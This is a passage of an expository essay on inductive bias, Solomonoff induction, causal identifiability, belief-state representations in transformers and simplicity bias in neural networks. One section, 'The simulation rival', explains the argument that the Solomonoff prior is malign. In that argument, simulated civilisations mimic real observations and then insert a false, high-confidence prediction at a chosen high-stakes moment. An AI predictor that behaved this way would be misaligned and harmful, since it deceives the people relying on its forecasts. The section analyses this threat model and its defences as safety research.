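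If someone built a system with a strong inductive bias towards relativity, three frames might be enough for it to settle on the theory. The author replies that such a bias is built-in knowledge and has to come from somewhere. That seems right, and it also applies to the wider claim about intelligence. The system would settle on relativity because its designers had built in that bias, and a system with an equally strong bias towards a false theory would settle on that theory just as quickly.

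### The simulation rival

Some of the programs that Solomonoff's predictor considers simulate universes, and some of those universes may contain intelligent beings. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that such beings might take control of the predictor's forecasts. Mark Xu restated the argument in the essay *The Solomonoff prior is malign*.

To predict a webcam's output, a program that simulates our universe must also specify where the webcam is and how to turn events there into digits. This takes extra bits, which lowers the program's prior weight. A rival short program could simulate a different universe, where a civilisation arises and works out that predictors like Solomonoff's may exist elsewhere. Its members would know that their own universe is one of the programs such a predictor considers. They could simulate other worlds, look for places where someone is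 about to rely on a prediction, and write the matching observations where a simple program would read them. The rival program needs to specify only their universe and where to read, because the inhabitants have already located the webcam.

If this saves bits, the rival explanation gets more weight than the true one. Suppose that our physics takes 300 bits and locating the webcam another 200, while the other universe takes 350 bits and reading its inhabitants' message another 100. The totals are 500 and 450, so the predictor gives the rival 2⁵⁰ times as much weight. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Observations cannot correct the odds as long as the inhabitants copy our world accurately. The inhabitants can wait until a prediction matters and then write a false one that serves their purposes, which the predictor would give with great confidence.

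This is compatible with Solomonoff's error bound. The rival program is eliminated once its false prediction fails, and the bound limits how often such errors can happen. But the bound gives an error about tomorrow's drizzle the same weight as an error about whether to launch a missile, so a few errors at moments somebody else has chosen could do great harm.

One reply is that if the simulation theory compresses our observations better than any other, perhaps we should believe that we live in a simulation, and anyone who disagrees should choose another prior. Defenders of the original argument can agree to choose another prior, since their point is that a program's length in some programming language need not match anyone's considered judgement about what is real. The rival theory gets its advantage from that mismatch.

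A second reply is to repair the prior. One could give every theory a generous fixed allowance for locating the observer, provided the location is easy to compute, so that the rival gains nothing by having its inhabitants do the search. This would remove the advantage described above but might leave others, because the prior would still depend on a choice of language and on assumptions about which observers count. Beings who wanted to influence the predictor would look for any remaining weakness. But not every flaw in a prior is useful to them, because beings who evolved in a universe that the flaw favours may share the same bias and aim their efforts at universes like their own.

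Another option is to leave the prior alone and make the predictor ask a person whenever its leading theories disagree. Each answer would remove the theories that predicted it wrongly, before anyone acted on their forecasts. The number of questions depends on how much more weight the hostile theories have than the true one. This safeguard is workable if the ratio is small, but at about 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 the guarantee would permit more questions than anyone could answer.

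The most practical reply is that no real machine can run programs containing civilisations, so a real learner may never consider the rival theory. A learner that penalises slow programs as well as long ones would discount it heavily. This protection is weaker for more capable learners, because a sufficiently capable system might work out what the inhabitants of such a program would want it to predict without simulating them in detail. Greater capability would then lead the system to consider a false theory, and its choice between the theories would still depend on the prior.

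## When accurate prediction identifies the hidden cause

More data never changes the relative odds that Solomonoff's predictor gives to two programs that print the same digits. Whether data can distinguish two rival causes depends on what the learner can observe. A hidden cause is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. Otherwise, only inductive bias can favour the true cause over rivals that fit the data equally well.

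### Which of two variables is the cause

Suppose that X and Y are each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that they agree 90% of the time. Both are then 1 in 45% of cases, both are 0 in another 45%, and each of the two mismatches makes up 5%. One theory is that X causes Y, with X set at random and Y copying it with a 10% chance of error. The rival theory is that Y causes X in the same way. Both theories imply the same four percentages, so no number of observed pairs can favour one over the other.

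Someone now sets Y to 1 by hand. If X causes Y, this has no effect on X, which is still 1 with a probability of 50%. If Y causes X, the change makes X equal to 1 with a probability of 90%. If X turns out to be 1 in a single trial, the odds shift by 9 to 5 towards "Y causes X". If X turns out to be 0, they shift by 5 to 1 towards "X causes Y".

In *Bayesian Causal Induction*, Ortega (2011) works through a similar case with a green and a red light that match three-quarters of the time. Seeing both lights on leaves the probability that green causes red at 1/2, where it started. Switching the green light on by hand and then seeing the red one light up raises it to 3/5. Ortega then connects a second, untested device with a green and a red spinner. A learner who assumes that the same colour is the cause in both devices can apply the result to the spinners, but one who allows every combination learns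 nothing about them.

Even in the first device, it matters which variable the experimenter sets. X and Y might both depend on a hidden switch, as the barometer's needle and the rain both depend on air pressure. Setting Y to 1 would leave X at 50%, as it would if X caused Y. To tell the two theories apart, the experimenter has to set X and watch Y.

With three or more variables, passive observation sometimes reveals the direction of causation, because different causal structures make different variables independent of each other. But Lin (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Theory Choice*, describes two structures that cannot be distinguished without experiments, even with infinite data. In one, Y is a cause of Z, and a policy that forces Y to 0 raises the chance that Z is 0 from 30% to 62.5%. In the other, the same policy leaves that chance at 30%. Any method with a high chance of choosing the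 right structure when one is true has an equally high chance of choosing the wrong structure when the other is true, so extra computing power cannot help.

Data scientists usually deal with such cases by assuming "Faithfulness", which rules out worlds where causal influences cancel exactly and hide a dependence. Its defenders say that such worlds are a negligible share of the possibilities. Lin replies that infinitely many other assumptions also exclude only a negligible share, and would favour different structures. He instead defends Faithfulness by arguing that no method finds the truth in every world, and that any method with the best achievable kind of convergence must fail in the worlds that Faithfulness excludes. This makes Faithfulness a sensible policy, but doesn't show that the actual world satisfies it.

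### Hidden factors that can be remixed

The same difficulty arises when a learner tries to recover several hidden factors at once, such as the position and the size of an object in a picture. Let a and b be two independent factors, each following a standard bell curve. Define two new factors:

u = (a + b) / √2 and v = (a − b) / √2

The variables u and v are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve as a and b, because the points (a, b) form a round cloud that looks the same when turned by 45 degrees. Since a and b can be calculated back from u and v, any program that draws pictures from a and b has a counterpart that draws the same pictures from u and v. But if a is position and b is size, changing u alone changes both position and size.

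Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independent, continuous factors, whatever their distributions, can always be remixed without changing the observations. One can stretch each factor into a bell curve, rotate, and undo the stretching. Infinitely many such remixes make every new factor depend on every old one. A representation is "disentangled" if each of its parts tracks one true factor. A representation that is disentangled for one set of factors is thoroughly mixed for another, and a learner that sees only the observations cannot tell which set is the true one. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning disentangled representations without labels is impossible unless the learner has an inductive bias and the data happen to suit it.

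They also tested how well existing biases worked. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six methods designed to encourage disentanglement. They ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds at each strength to fix the random choices made in training. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. The researchers found no reliable way to recognise a good run without labels. They also took the settings that scored best on one data set and measure and used them on a different data set with a different measure. These settings did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9% of trials.

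All six methods used the same network architecture, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger networks would do better. The theorem, however, applies to networks of any size.

### Information that makes a cause identifiable

Data from a second environment can help distinguish a and b from their remixes. Suppose that in a new set of pictures the spread of a doubles while b stays the same. The cloud of points stretches into an ellipse along the a axis, so u and v, which were independent, now have a correlation of 0.6. A learner that assumes the true factors are independent in both environments can therefore reject u and v. It needs that assumption because the pictures don't show that the true factors must be independent.

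An auxiliary variable, such as a time stamp or a class label, can also help a learner identify the hidden factors, because it splits the data into groups in which those factors behave differently. Aapo Hyvärinen and others have proved that if the factors are independent within each group and their distributions vary enough between groups, a learner can recover them even when the observations mix them in complicated ways, though it can't determine their order or the scale on which to measure each one. Locatello and colleagues consider such results on time structure a promising direction. They also suggest letting the learner interact with the system and telling it which observations belong together.

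A learner can also miss the true cause because its hypotheses leave out a relevant factor. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt imagines an economist who infers shoppers' preferences from the drinks they buy. If the model omits the weather, it may still predict purchases well, but shoppers' liking for cold drinks on hot days will distort the "utility" variable meant to represent their preferences.

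A commenter on the essay objected that a sufficiently capable system would not stay with a bad model but would try other kinds until one appeared to fit. The objection is fair if temperature has a detectable effect on the data, but a wider search cannot distinguish between observationally equivalent theories.

### What perfect prediction forces a learner to keep

Computational mechanics, a theory that began with the study of chaotic systems, defines exactly what information about the past a learner must still retain to predict perfectly. Two pasts belong to the same "causal state" if every possible future has the same probability after one as after the other. A perfect predictor must distinguish pasts in different causal states, because its forecasts for them must eventually differ, but it can forget all other differences between pasts. A causal state summarises what the past reveals about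 the future and, despite its name, need not correspond to a cause.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a source that prints a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. Someone starts reading at an unknown point. If the first two digits are 01, the next must be the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely if the first two digits are 10, because the reader can't tell where in the cycle the source is. The forecasts differ one step later. After 01, the digit after next is certainly 0, while after 10 it has a 75% chance of being 1. A learner trained only to predict the next digit must therefore distinguish these two pasts, or its forecast at the following step will be worse than it could be.

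Causal states may be coarser than the true state of the world. If two states of the atmosphere lead to the same barometer readings and the same rain forever, a perfect forecaster can treat them as one. Trained networks are not perfect forecasters and may retain even less information. For example, some models of the board game Othello retain only enough to work out the legal moves.

Prediction can also require more states than the source has. A hidden Markov model is a source that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Shai and colleagues studied a five-state source, the Random-Random-XOR process, for which an observer can have 36 different belief states. They also note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data. The data determine a minimal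 description of the process, but not which mechanism produced them.

### Belief states inside networks

Shai and colleagues began from Sutskever's remark about "underlying reality", which they considered natural but not formal. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on symbols from known hidden Markov models. They looked for the belief states in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer. In theory, the belief states for a source with three hidden states should form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression on the 64 numbers in the residual stream recovered this fractal. The fractal disappeared when the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

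The Random-Random-XOR process was a harder test, because many of its 36 belief states lead to the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-symbol forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information about symbols beyond the next one, as the theory requires.

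These results support the idea that prediction leads to a latent theory, but they are partly due to inductive bias. A hand-built transformer predicts the same process perfectly without storing the belief states in this linear form. Perfect prediction therefore requires the information in the belief states but not their linear arrangement, which training must have favoured. The experiment also used tiny sources, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, and did not test whether the network used the belief states to make its predictions.

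The description a network learns can also differ greatly from the process that produced its data. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on sequences that a model with a single quantum bit can generate but no finite hidden Markov model can. The networks' internal numbers matched the states of that quantum bit. But an ordinary computer generated the sequences, so the quantum bit was a compact way to describe them and had no physical part in producing them.

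A preference for compact descriptions can temporarily lead a network to a false theory. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into one stream of symbols. A full joint description of the hidden state needs 242 dimensions, while tracking the five processes separately needs only 10. Networks trained on this stream used about 10. The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones, which made the separate description inaccurate. The networks still adopted it within a few hundred training steps, even when it predicted worse. Where the noise was strong, further training moved them to a larger and more accurate description, because the error affected their predictions.

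Later tests used ordinary language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had no further training, so they had to infer each source from the string itself. The researchers could recover belief states from the language models' activity with a best R² of between 0.83 and 0.99. When they edited this activity to match a different belief state, the forecasts for the next letter changed accordingly, so the information affects predictions.

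The forecasts were less impressive. Those of the main model tested were typically about as accurate as the forecasts of a rule that uses only the last four letters or so. The researchers also picked sources that the models predict well, and left open whether the models use the extra information to forecast letters further ahead.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language. A language model wrote ordinary text while one of eight hidden influences nudged its choice of words. The active influence changed from time to time, always to a neighbour on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text tracked the belief state with an R² of 0.49. A control network trained on text with the same eight influences but no ring reached 0.41. Most of the first network's success therefore came from recognising the current influence, and only a little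 from knowing how the influences follow one another. Its representations still reflected the ring. Among all 2,520 ways to order eight states on a ring, the true order fitted them best, while it fitted the controls' representations no better than a typical order.

### Success under changed conditions

All these tests concern prediction on similar data, or information about it. Steinhardt proposed a more demanding test, which is whether a latent variable supports good predictions in a wide range of counterfactual situations as well as in the one that supplied the data. To pass, the variable would have to be right in every aspect that someone could measure in one of those situations, but its other aspects could still be wrong.

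In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that a decision-making agent that performs well enough under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. For an optimal agent, the model is exact.

The example of X and Y shows why. Someone tells the agent that they will set Y to 1, and offers it a choice between a fixed payment and a bet that pays a dollar if X is 1. An agent that maximises its expected winnings prefers any fixed payment above 50 cents if X causes Y, but only one above 90 cents if Y causes X. An observer can therefore find the direction of causation by raising the payment gradually until the agent switches to it. The proof applies the same method to whole networks of variables, and recovers the causes of whatever affects the agent's reward.

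The theorem assumes that the agent learns what has changed before it acts, and that its decision doesn't affect the other variables that matter to its reward. It also assumes that the best action differs between environments, since otherwise one fixed habit would do well everywhere and reveal nothing. The changes must also include interventions on each relevant variable.

If these assumptions hold, a learner that succeeds under changed conditions must have learned a large part of a true latent theory. This connects two readings of the claim about intelligence, but it doesn't show that capability produces such success. The theorem also counts against the claim, because if the training data cannot identify the causal model, they cannot guarantee good performance under all those changes, which would reveal the model. A learner that has seen only matched pairs of X and Y has to guess which way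 the bet will go, however intelligent it is.

Richens, Everitt and two colleagues published a related theorem in 2025 about agents that can achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps, with a success rate close to the best possible. The theorem assumes that the environment has fixed rules and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. An observer can then work out from the agent's choices how likely each action is to lead to each state, and the estimates improve as the goals get longer. To measure how often a door opens, for example, the observer offers the agent a choice between making it open at most 60 times in 100 attempts and making it open more than 60 times. The observer repeats the offer with other numbers, and the number at which the agent changes its preference reveals the door's success rate. An agent that pursues only immediate goals may not need a model of how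 its actions change the environment.

This theorem supports the view that general competence requires a model of the environment. It tells us less about hidden causes, because the agent can observe everything in the environment. What it means for an agent to contain a model is also open to dispute. In both proofs, the observer extracts the model by giving the agent a long series of choices. An agent that looked up its responses in an enormous table would give the same answers, just as the forecaster in the barometer example could rely on a long list of exceptions.

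### Language models with nearly equal loss

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that even the lowest possible loss leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined. They trained a transformer on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Every such string follows two rules: it has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the model openings that break the second rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether it still balanced the letters, in this case by adding "bb".

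Such openings never occur in the training data, so the network's handling of them does not affect the loss. The network balanced the letters in 43.7% of cases, compared with none before training. Two other networks, which received extra training intended to help or to hinder this behaviour, reached the same test loss but succeeded at very different rates. Reizinger and colleagues therefore attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias. The language was artificial and the network small, but the argument applies wherever a prompt has zero probability in the training data.

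Real text rarely gives a prompt exactly zero probability, but very rare prompts cause almost the same problem. Suppose one prompt in a million calls for a certain skill, and the correct probabilities for its two possible answers are 60% and 40%. A model that swaps them gives the wrong answer as its best guess, but its average loss rises by about a ten-millionth of a bit per prompt. Reizinger and colleagues use a similar swap to prove a result about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For certain sources of text, a model with this ability and a model without it can have losses that are arbitrarily close.

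Accurate prediction can also fail to determine a model's internal representations. Earlier work showed that, for a broad class of models that includes standard language models, two models with identical predictions have the same final representations up to a linear transformation if the data are varied enough. Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that this need not hold when the predictions are only nearly equal by the usual measure. Two models can both come close to the best possible loss and still have very different representations. The researchers observed this in networks trained to classify photographs.

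They also defined a stricter measure of closeness, under which similar predictions do guarantee similar representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations. This gives some support to the idea that larger models converge, but networks that share a bias could converge on the same false theory.

### Natural latents

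John Wentworth and David Lorell have asked which hidden variables two good predictors would have to share, even if their theories differ. They call their answer "natural latents". Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 2,000 times and splits the record into two halves. Once you know the coin's bias, seeing one half doesn't help you predict the other, and you can estimate the bias closely from either half alone. A natural latent is a variable with both of these properties.

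Such a variable carries over from one theory to another for the following reason. Suppose two learners make the same predictions. The first learner's theory has a variable, R, that can be calculated exactly from either half of the data. The second learner's theory has a different variable, S, and the halves are independent once S is known. Given S, the value of R calculated from one half is therefore independent of the value calculated from the other. But the two values are always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if they are fixed. So S determines R, and the second learner's theory contains the first learner's variable. Wentworth and Lorell show that this result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately, as they do for the coin.

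This is one of the better arguments for expecting capable learners to share concepts, because they don't need to share a programming language or architecture. But it applies only where natural latents exist. In the example of X and Y, all four combinations of values occur, so the only variable that one can calculate exactly both from X alone and from Y alone is a constant. Conditioning on a constant doesn't make X and Y independent, so there is no exact natural latent, and the method can't help decide which variable is the cause.

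Another objection is that a data set may contain far too many natural latents. What all dogs have in common may be one, but so may what grey three-legged dogs have in common, or any other subset of dogs. Twenty dogs form more than a million subsets, and no learner could keep a concept for each. The argument about R and S partly answers this. For any one way of dividing the data into parts, two natural latents must each determine the other, so they carry the same information. There are many latents because there are many ways to choose which things to group together and how to divide them. Two learners that make the same choice will arrive at matching concepts, but the theorem does not determine which choice a learner will make. That depends on the learner's inductive bias.

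## The preference for simple functions measured in neural networks

Researchers can measure part of a neural network's inductive bias directly. A network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Its parameters set the strength of the connections between units and together determine a function from inputs to outputs. Training usually relies on stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters that reduce the error on a sample of the training data.

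### Why large networks should fail

Griffiths's eighth-degree curves had nine adjustable coefficients for ten data points, and they fit the noise. Modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so one would expect them to do worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trace the puzzle to the statistician Leo Breiman, who asked in 1995 why networks with so many parameters don't overfit, meaning fit accidents of the training data and so predict new cases poorly.

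The 2023 preprint of their paper describes a demonstration that made the puzzle famous. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs, and did so again after the researchers replaced the labels with random ones, so it could memorise arbitrary labels. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to label a hundred new photographs, and such a network could produce almost any of them while still scoring perfectly on the training photographs. Nearly all of these labellings are about 10% accurate, no better than guessing, yet networks trained on the real labels do far better. Counting the functions that fit the training data therefore doesn't predict which one training will find.

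### Weakening the bias while the network still fits

Mingard and colleagues studied a problem small enough to analyse in detail. The input is seven binary digits and the output is 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so a list of 128 outputs describes a function completely. This gives 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Their network had ten layers, with 40 units in each hidden layer, and could represent every one of these functions.

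To measure the network's bias before any training, they set its parameters at random, recorded the resulting function and repeated this 100 million times. A function's prior probability, P(f), is the chance that a random setting produces it. They measured complexity with a method from file compression, Lempel-Ziv, which gives a low score to a list of outputs that keeps repeating earlier patterns. This is a stand-in for description length, which no program can compute in general. Earlier work on a common type of network had found that a function's probability has an upper limit of roughly

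P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b)

where K is the function's complexity and a and b are constants. Probability therefore falls exponentially as complexity rises.

That work could not show that the bias caused good generalisation, because researchers could not change the bias much and some other property of the networks might have been responsible. Mingard and colleagues found a way to change it by varying the width of the bell curve from which they drew the starting parameters. In their networks, whose units apply an S-shaped function called tanh, a wider bell curve gives a weaker preference for simple functions. They compared standard deviations of 1 and 8 using the same architecture, so both networks could represent the same functions.

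They trained both networks until they made no errors on 64 of the 128 inputs, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set. A learner that chose one of them at random did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased network generalised much better than the weakly biased one. When the target was very complex, both did badly. Across training runs from 1,000 random starting points, the function that the strongly biased network found most often was usually simpler than the target, while the weakly biased network usually found functions more complex than the target.

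This is the most direct available test of bias separately from capacity, because both networks could represent every function and both fitted the training data perfectly. Different starting parameters might also change how training proceeds, so Mingard and colleagues predicted the results without simulating the training. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a probability of 0.9⁶⁴, about 1 in 850, of fitting 64 randomly drawn examples. They multiplied such probabilities by the prior to forecast how complex the learned functions would be. The forecasts matched the main trends for both networks, so the difference in bias explains most of the difference in results, although training may have smaller effects.

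Mingard and colleagues estimate that even in the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This preference was still too weak to offset the greater number of complex functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each extra bit also halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel, and a random setting of the parameters is about as likely to give a simple function as a complex one. The strongly biased network came close to this balance. If probability instead falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), where K is the complexity in bits, the functions at one level of complexity are together about 1,000 times as probable as those 100 bits simpler.

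Another experiment, with 100 training inputs, limited the networks' capacity by discarding every learned function above a chosen complexity. All the learners did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As the limit rose above that level, the random learner's error increased steadily, but the strongly biased network's error changed little. A larger set of hypotheses, which harmed Griffiths's curve-fitters, therefore does little harm to a learner with a suitable preference among them.

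Networks with a weaker simplicity bias also made more errors in image recognition, with training sets of 1,000 handwritten digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. On the digits, their disadvantage shrank when Mingard and colleagues corrupted a quarter or half of the labels, which made the target more complex. This evidence is less decisive because the problems were too large for them to repeat the full calculation. They also could not make the bias much stronger than usual, and they note that too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to find.

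### Whether real data are simple

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that all these learners would do equally badly if every target function were equally likely, so the simplicity bias helps only if real targets tend to be simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested whether they are by using trained networks to compress the labels in real data sets (*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*).

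Listing 10,000 yes-or-no labels takes 10,000 bits. If a network gives the right label a probability of 90% each time, a standard coding method can store the labels in about 1,520 bits, provided whoever decodes them also has the network. If describing the network takes another 3,000 bits, the total is still less than half the original length. Random labels would almost never allow this, since the probability of saving k bits is at most 2^(1−k). Goldblum and colleagues achieved large savings on most of the tables of data they tried and on two sets of photographs. For these data, the savings rule out the no-free-lunch theorem's assumption that every labeling is equally likely.

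They also took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and gave the pictures to a convolutional network. Such networks are designed to detect local patterns in images, and these pictures had none. The network still predicted the labels well, and its simplicity alone guaranteed most of that performance. This suggests that a general preference for simple functions can suit data from many fields. But researchers build data sets around questions they expect to have learnable answers, so these examples may be simpler than the world as a whole. Also, even when labels compress well, the process that produced them may not be the simplest one that could have.

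Language models have a similar preference. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas containing addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that generates it. The probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 models gave to a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity. Davinci, the version with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than the much smaller Ada did.

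The comparison between Davinci and Ada involved only trained models, so it doesn't show whether size itself strengthens the preference. The larger model may have learned more from the regular sequences in its training text. To test for a preference before training, the researchers generated strings of ten binary symbols from GPT-2 models with random parameters. Strings that repeat a short block, such as 0101010101, were exponentially more common than strings without such repetition. Trained GPT-2 models favoured simple strings even more strongly. Some of the preference therefore comes from the architecture and how its parameters are initialised, and training adds to it.

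### Soft preferences in flexible models

Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of Goldblum's co-authors, argues that the success of large networks needs no new theory. His *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recommends giving a model a wide range of possible functions and a "soft" inductive bias, a preference for simple solutions that strong enough data can override. Data cannot override a hard restriction, such as allowing only straight lines. His talk slides, *How do we build a general intelligence?* (2024), distinguish a model's support, the solutions it allows, from its inductive biases, which make some of those solutions more likely than others. A model with wide support can be flexible and still usually produce simple functions.

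Goldblum and colleagues fitted high-degree polynomials with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the square of its power, so a coefficient on x⁸ is penalized 64 times as heavily as an equal coefficient on x. With few data points, the penalized polynomial did at least as well as a low-degree one, and with many it did at least as well as a high-degree one without the penalty. They got a similar result when they combined a small image-recognition network with a large one and penalized reliance on the large one. The combination did well on both small and large data sets, whereas each network alone did well on only one.

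Existing theory can also explain why the number of parameters matters less than one might expect. One of the guarantees that Goldblum and colleagues use says that, except with probability δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the description length of the learned function and n is the number of training examples. The formula doesn't mention the number of parameters. If K is 1,000 bits, n is 50,000 and δ is 1%, the true error exceeds the training error by at most 8.4 percentage points. A network that had memorised 50,000 random yes-or-no labels would need a description of about 50,000 bits. The formula would then allow a gap of 59 points, which guarantees nothing, because guessing is wrong only half the time.

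Wilson also argues that other models share the supposedly strange behaviour of neural networks, such as fitting noisy data perfectly and still predicting well. This supports the view that generalisation is made possible by a suitable preference rather than by some special power of neural networks. The guarantee applies once training has found a function with a short description, but it doesn't explain why training finds one. Mingard's experiments help explain this.

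### Double descent and larger models

Double descent is evidence that larger networks keep the benefit of simplicity, even though they can represent more complex functions. As researchers add parameters to a model, its error on new cases often falls and then rises, as the trade-off between bias and variance predicts. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit all its training data. Adding more parameters makes the error fall again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues brought this second descent to wide attention in 2018.

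Once models are large enough to fit the training data perfectly, a better fit can't explain why larger ones generalise better. In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger inferred that larger models do better on the inductive biases of gradient descent. If those biases are roughly a preference for simplicity, then, surprisingly, larger models with no training error are simpler than smaller ones. Hubinger meant that whatever essential structure they have is simpler, not that their parameters take fewer bits to write down, since parameters contain a lot of noise.

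He argued that inductive bias still matters as machine learning grows. Enough data can outweigh a Bayesian learner's prior, but if models grow along with their data, they may continue to have more than enough capacity to fit all of it. Their biases then determine which of the many functions that fit the data they learn.

One commenter on the essay, samsamoa, pointed out that double descent appears only when training continues far longer than necessary. In practice, engineers often stop when performance on held-back data stops improving, and larger models then get steadily better without any peak in error. Hubinger accepted that this could remove the peak, but thought double descent still helped to explain why larger models are better. Another commenter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, doubted that double descent occurs in most realistic settings. He also expected powerful systems to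 have too few parameters to fit all their data, which would put them below the threshold.

Another commenter, John Maxwell, objected to the word "simple". Smoothness, meaning that a function's output changes little when its input changes little, is different from having a short description. A wave that jumps between two heights has a short description but isn't smooth, while a long random walk in small steps is fairly smooth but takes many bits to describe. Gradient descent may favour smoothness, in which case its success wouldn't show that it favours short descriptions.

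Wilson's work on effective dimensionality makes Hubinger's claim more plausible for models that fit all their data. Effective dimensionality counts the directions in which changing the parameters would noticeably raise the training loss, so a model with many parameters can have a low count if most of them hardly affect that loss. Wilson uses this count to explain double descent as an effect of Occam's razor, and adds that averaging the predictions of many parameter settings reduces the peak in test error. But the count depends on how the training loss changes near one solution, and a low count does not by itself show that the function has a short description.

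### Deep learning as a cheap Solomonoff predictor

A bolder proposal is that training a large network approximates Solomonoff's predictor, which gives shorter programs more weight. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, by Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, discusses an argument for this that Lucius had presented in a talk. The argument treats settings of the network's parameters as programs. Suppose that 100 bits specify all the parameters together. A simple function might require fixed values for only 20 of those bits, leaving 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ settings produce it. Only 2⁷⁰ settings produce a function that requires 30 fixed bits. A random setting is therefore about 1,000 times as likely to produce the simpler function. Solomonoff's weights give the same ratio for two programs that differ in length by ten bits.

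If training finds functions roughly in proportion to the number of parameter settings that produce them, it will also favour simple functions. Mingard and colleagues found support for that assumption in the networks and tasks they tested. Goldblum and colleagues cite experiments in which networks generalised without gradient-based training, which suggests that much of the preference comes from the architecture.

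Lucius said that the derivation involved "a lot of hand waving", and two of its steps are especially weak. One requires the network to behave like a general-purpose computer with limited resources. But a standard transformer does a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it can't run some short programs that need many steps. Goldblum and colleagues cite work in which transformers failed on simple recursive problems or learned shortcuts that generalised badly. A function with a short program in an ordinary programming language may therefore have no short equivalent in a network.

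The other weak step concerns what training can find. Dmitry argued that gradient descent reaches only solutions it can build up through small improvements. His example was parity. Someone secretly chooses some of 100 binary inputs, and the output is 1 if an odd number of the chosen inputs are 1. It takes only 100 bits to say which inputs count, and ordinary algebra can find them from a few hundred examples. But on random data, a guess that includes one wrong input agrees with the correct answer only half the time, no more often than a completely wrong guess, so gradient descent gets no signal that it is close. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this problem because it considers all programs at once.

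Lucius agreed that what gradient descent can find matters greatly, and called the talk a simplified story. But he thought a system could start with local search and acquire better methods of thinking, such as logic, that let it reach more distant ideas. Kaarel was more doubtful, arguing that people often invent mathematical concepts by working out which concept they need, and that local search cannot do this.

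The comparison with Solomonoff's predictor explains why a preference for simple functions might arise in networks, but the proofs about the predictor don't carry over to them. Even if they did, a network that approximated the predictor could, like the predictor itself, use only length to distinguish between theories that predict the same observations.

### When the preference does harm

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for practical tasks on which the usual preference for simple functions makes networks worse. They altered this preference by changing the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its total input. Most networks use ReLU or something close to it. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. They instead had a program design the function by repeatedly training a new network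 with a candidate function, testing the network on held-back data, and adjusting the candidate to improve the result.

In image classification, the program gained little over ReLU, and when it started from ReLU it arrived at a curve much like one that engineers already use. But when the network had to predict the digit in a picture as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the new activation functions improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. The new functions also helped on 16 data sets in table form, where standard networks usually do worse than decision trees, a method that splits the data by a series of yes-or-no questions. A small change in a table, such as Saturday becoming Sunday, can change the right answer abruptly, and ReLU networks tend to smooth over such jumps.

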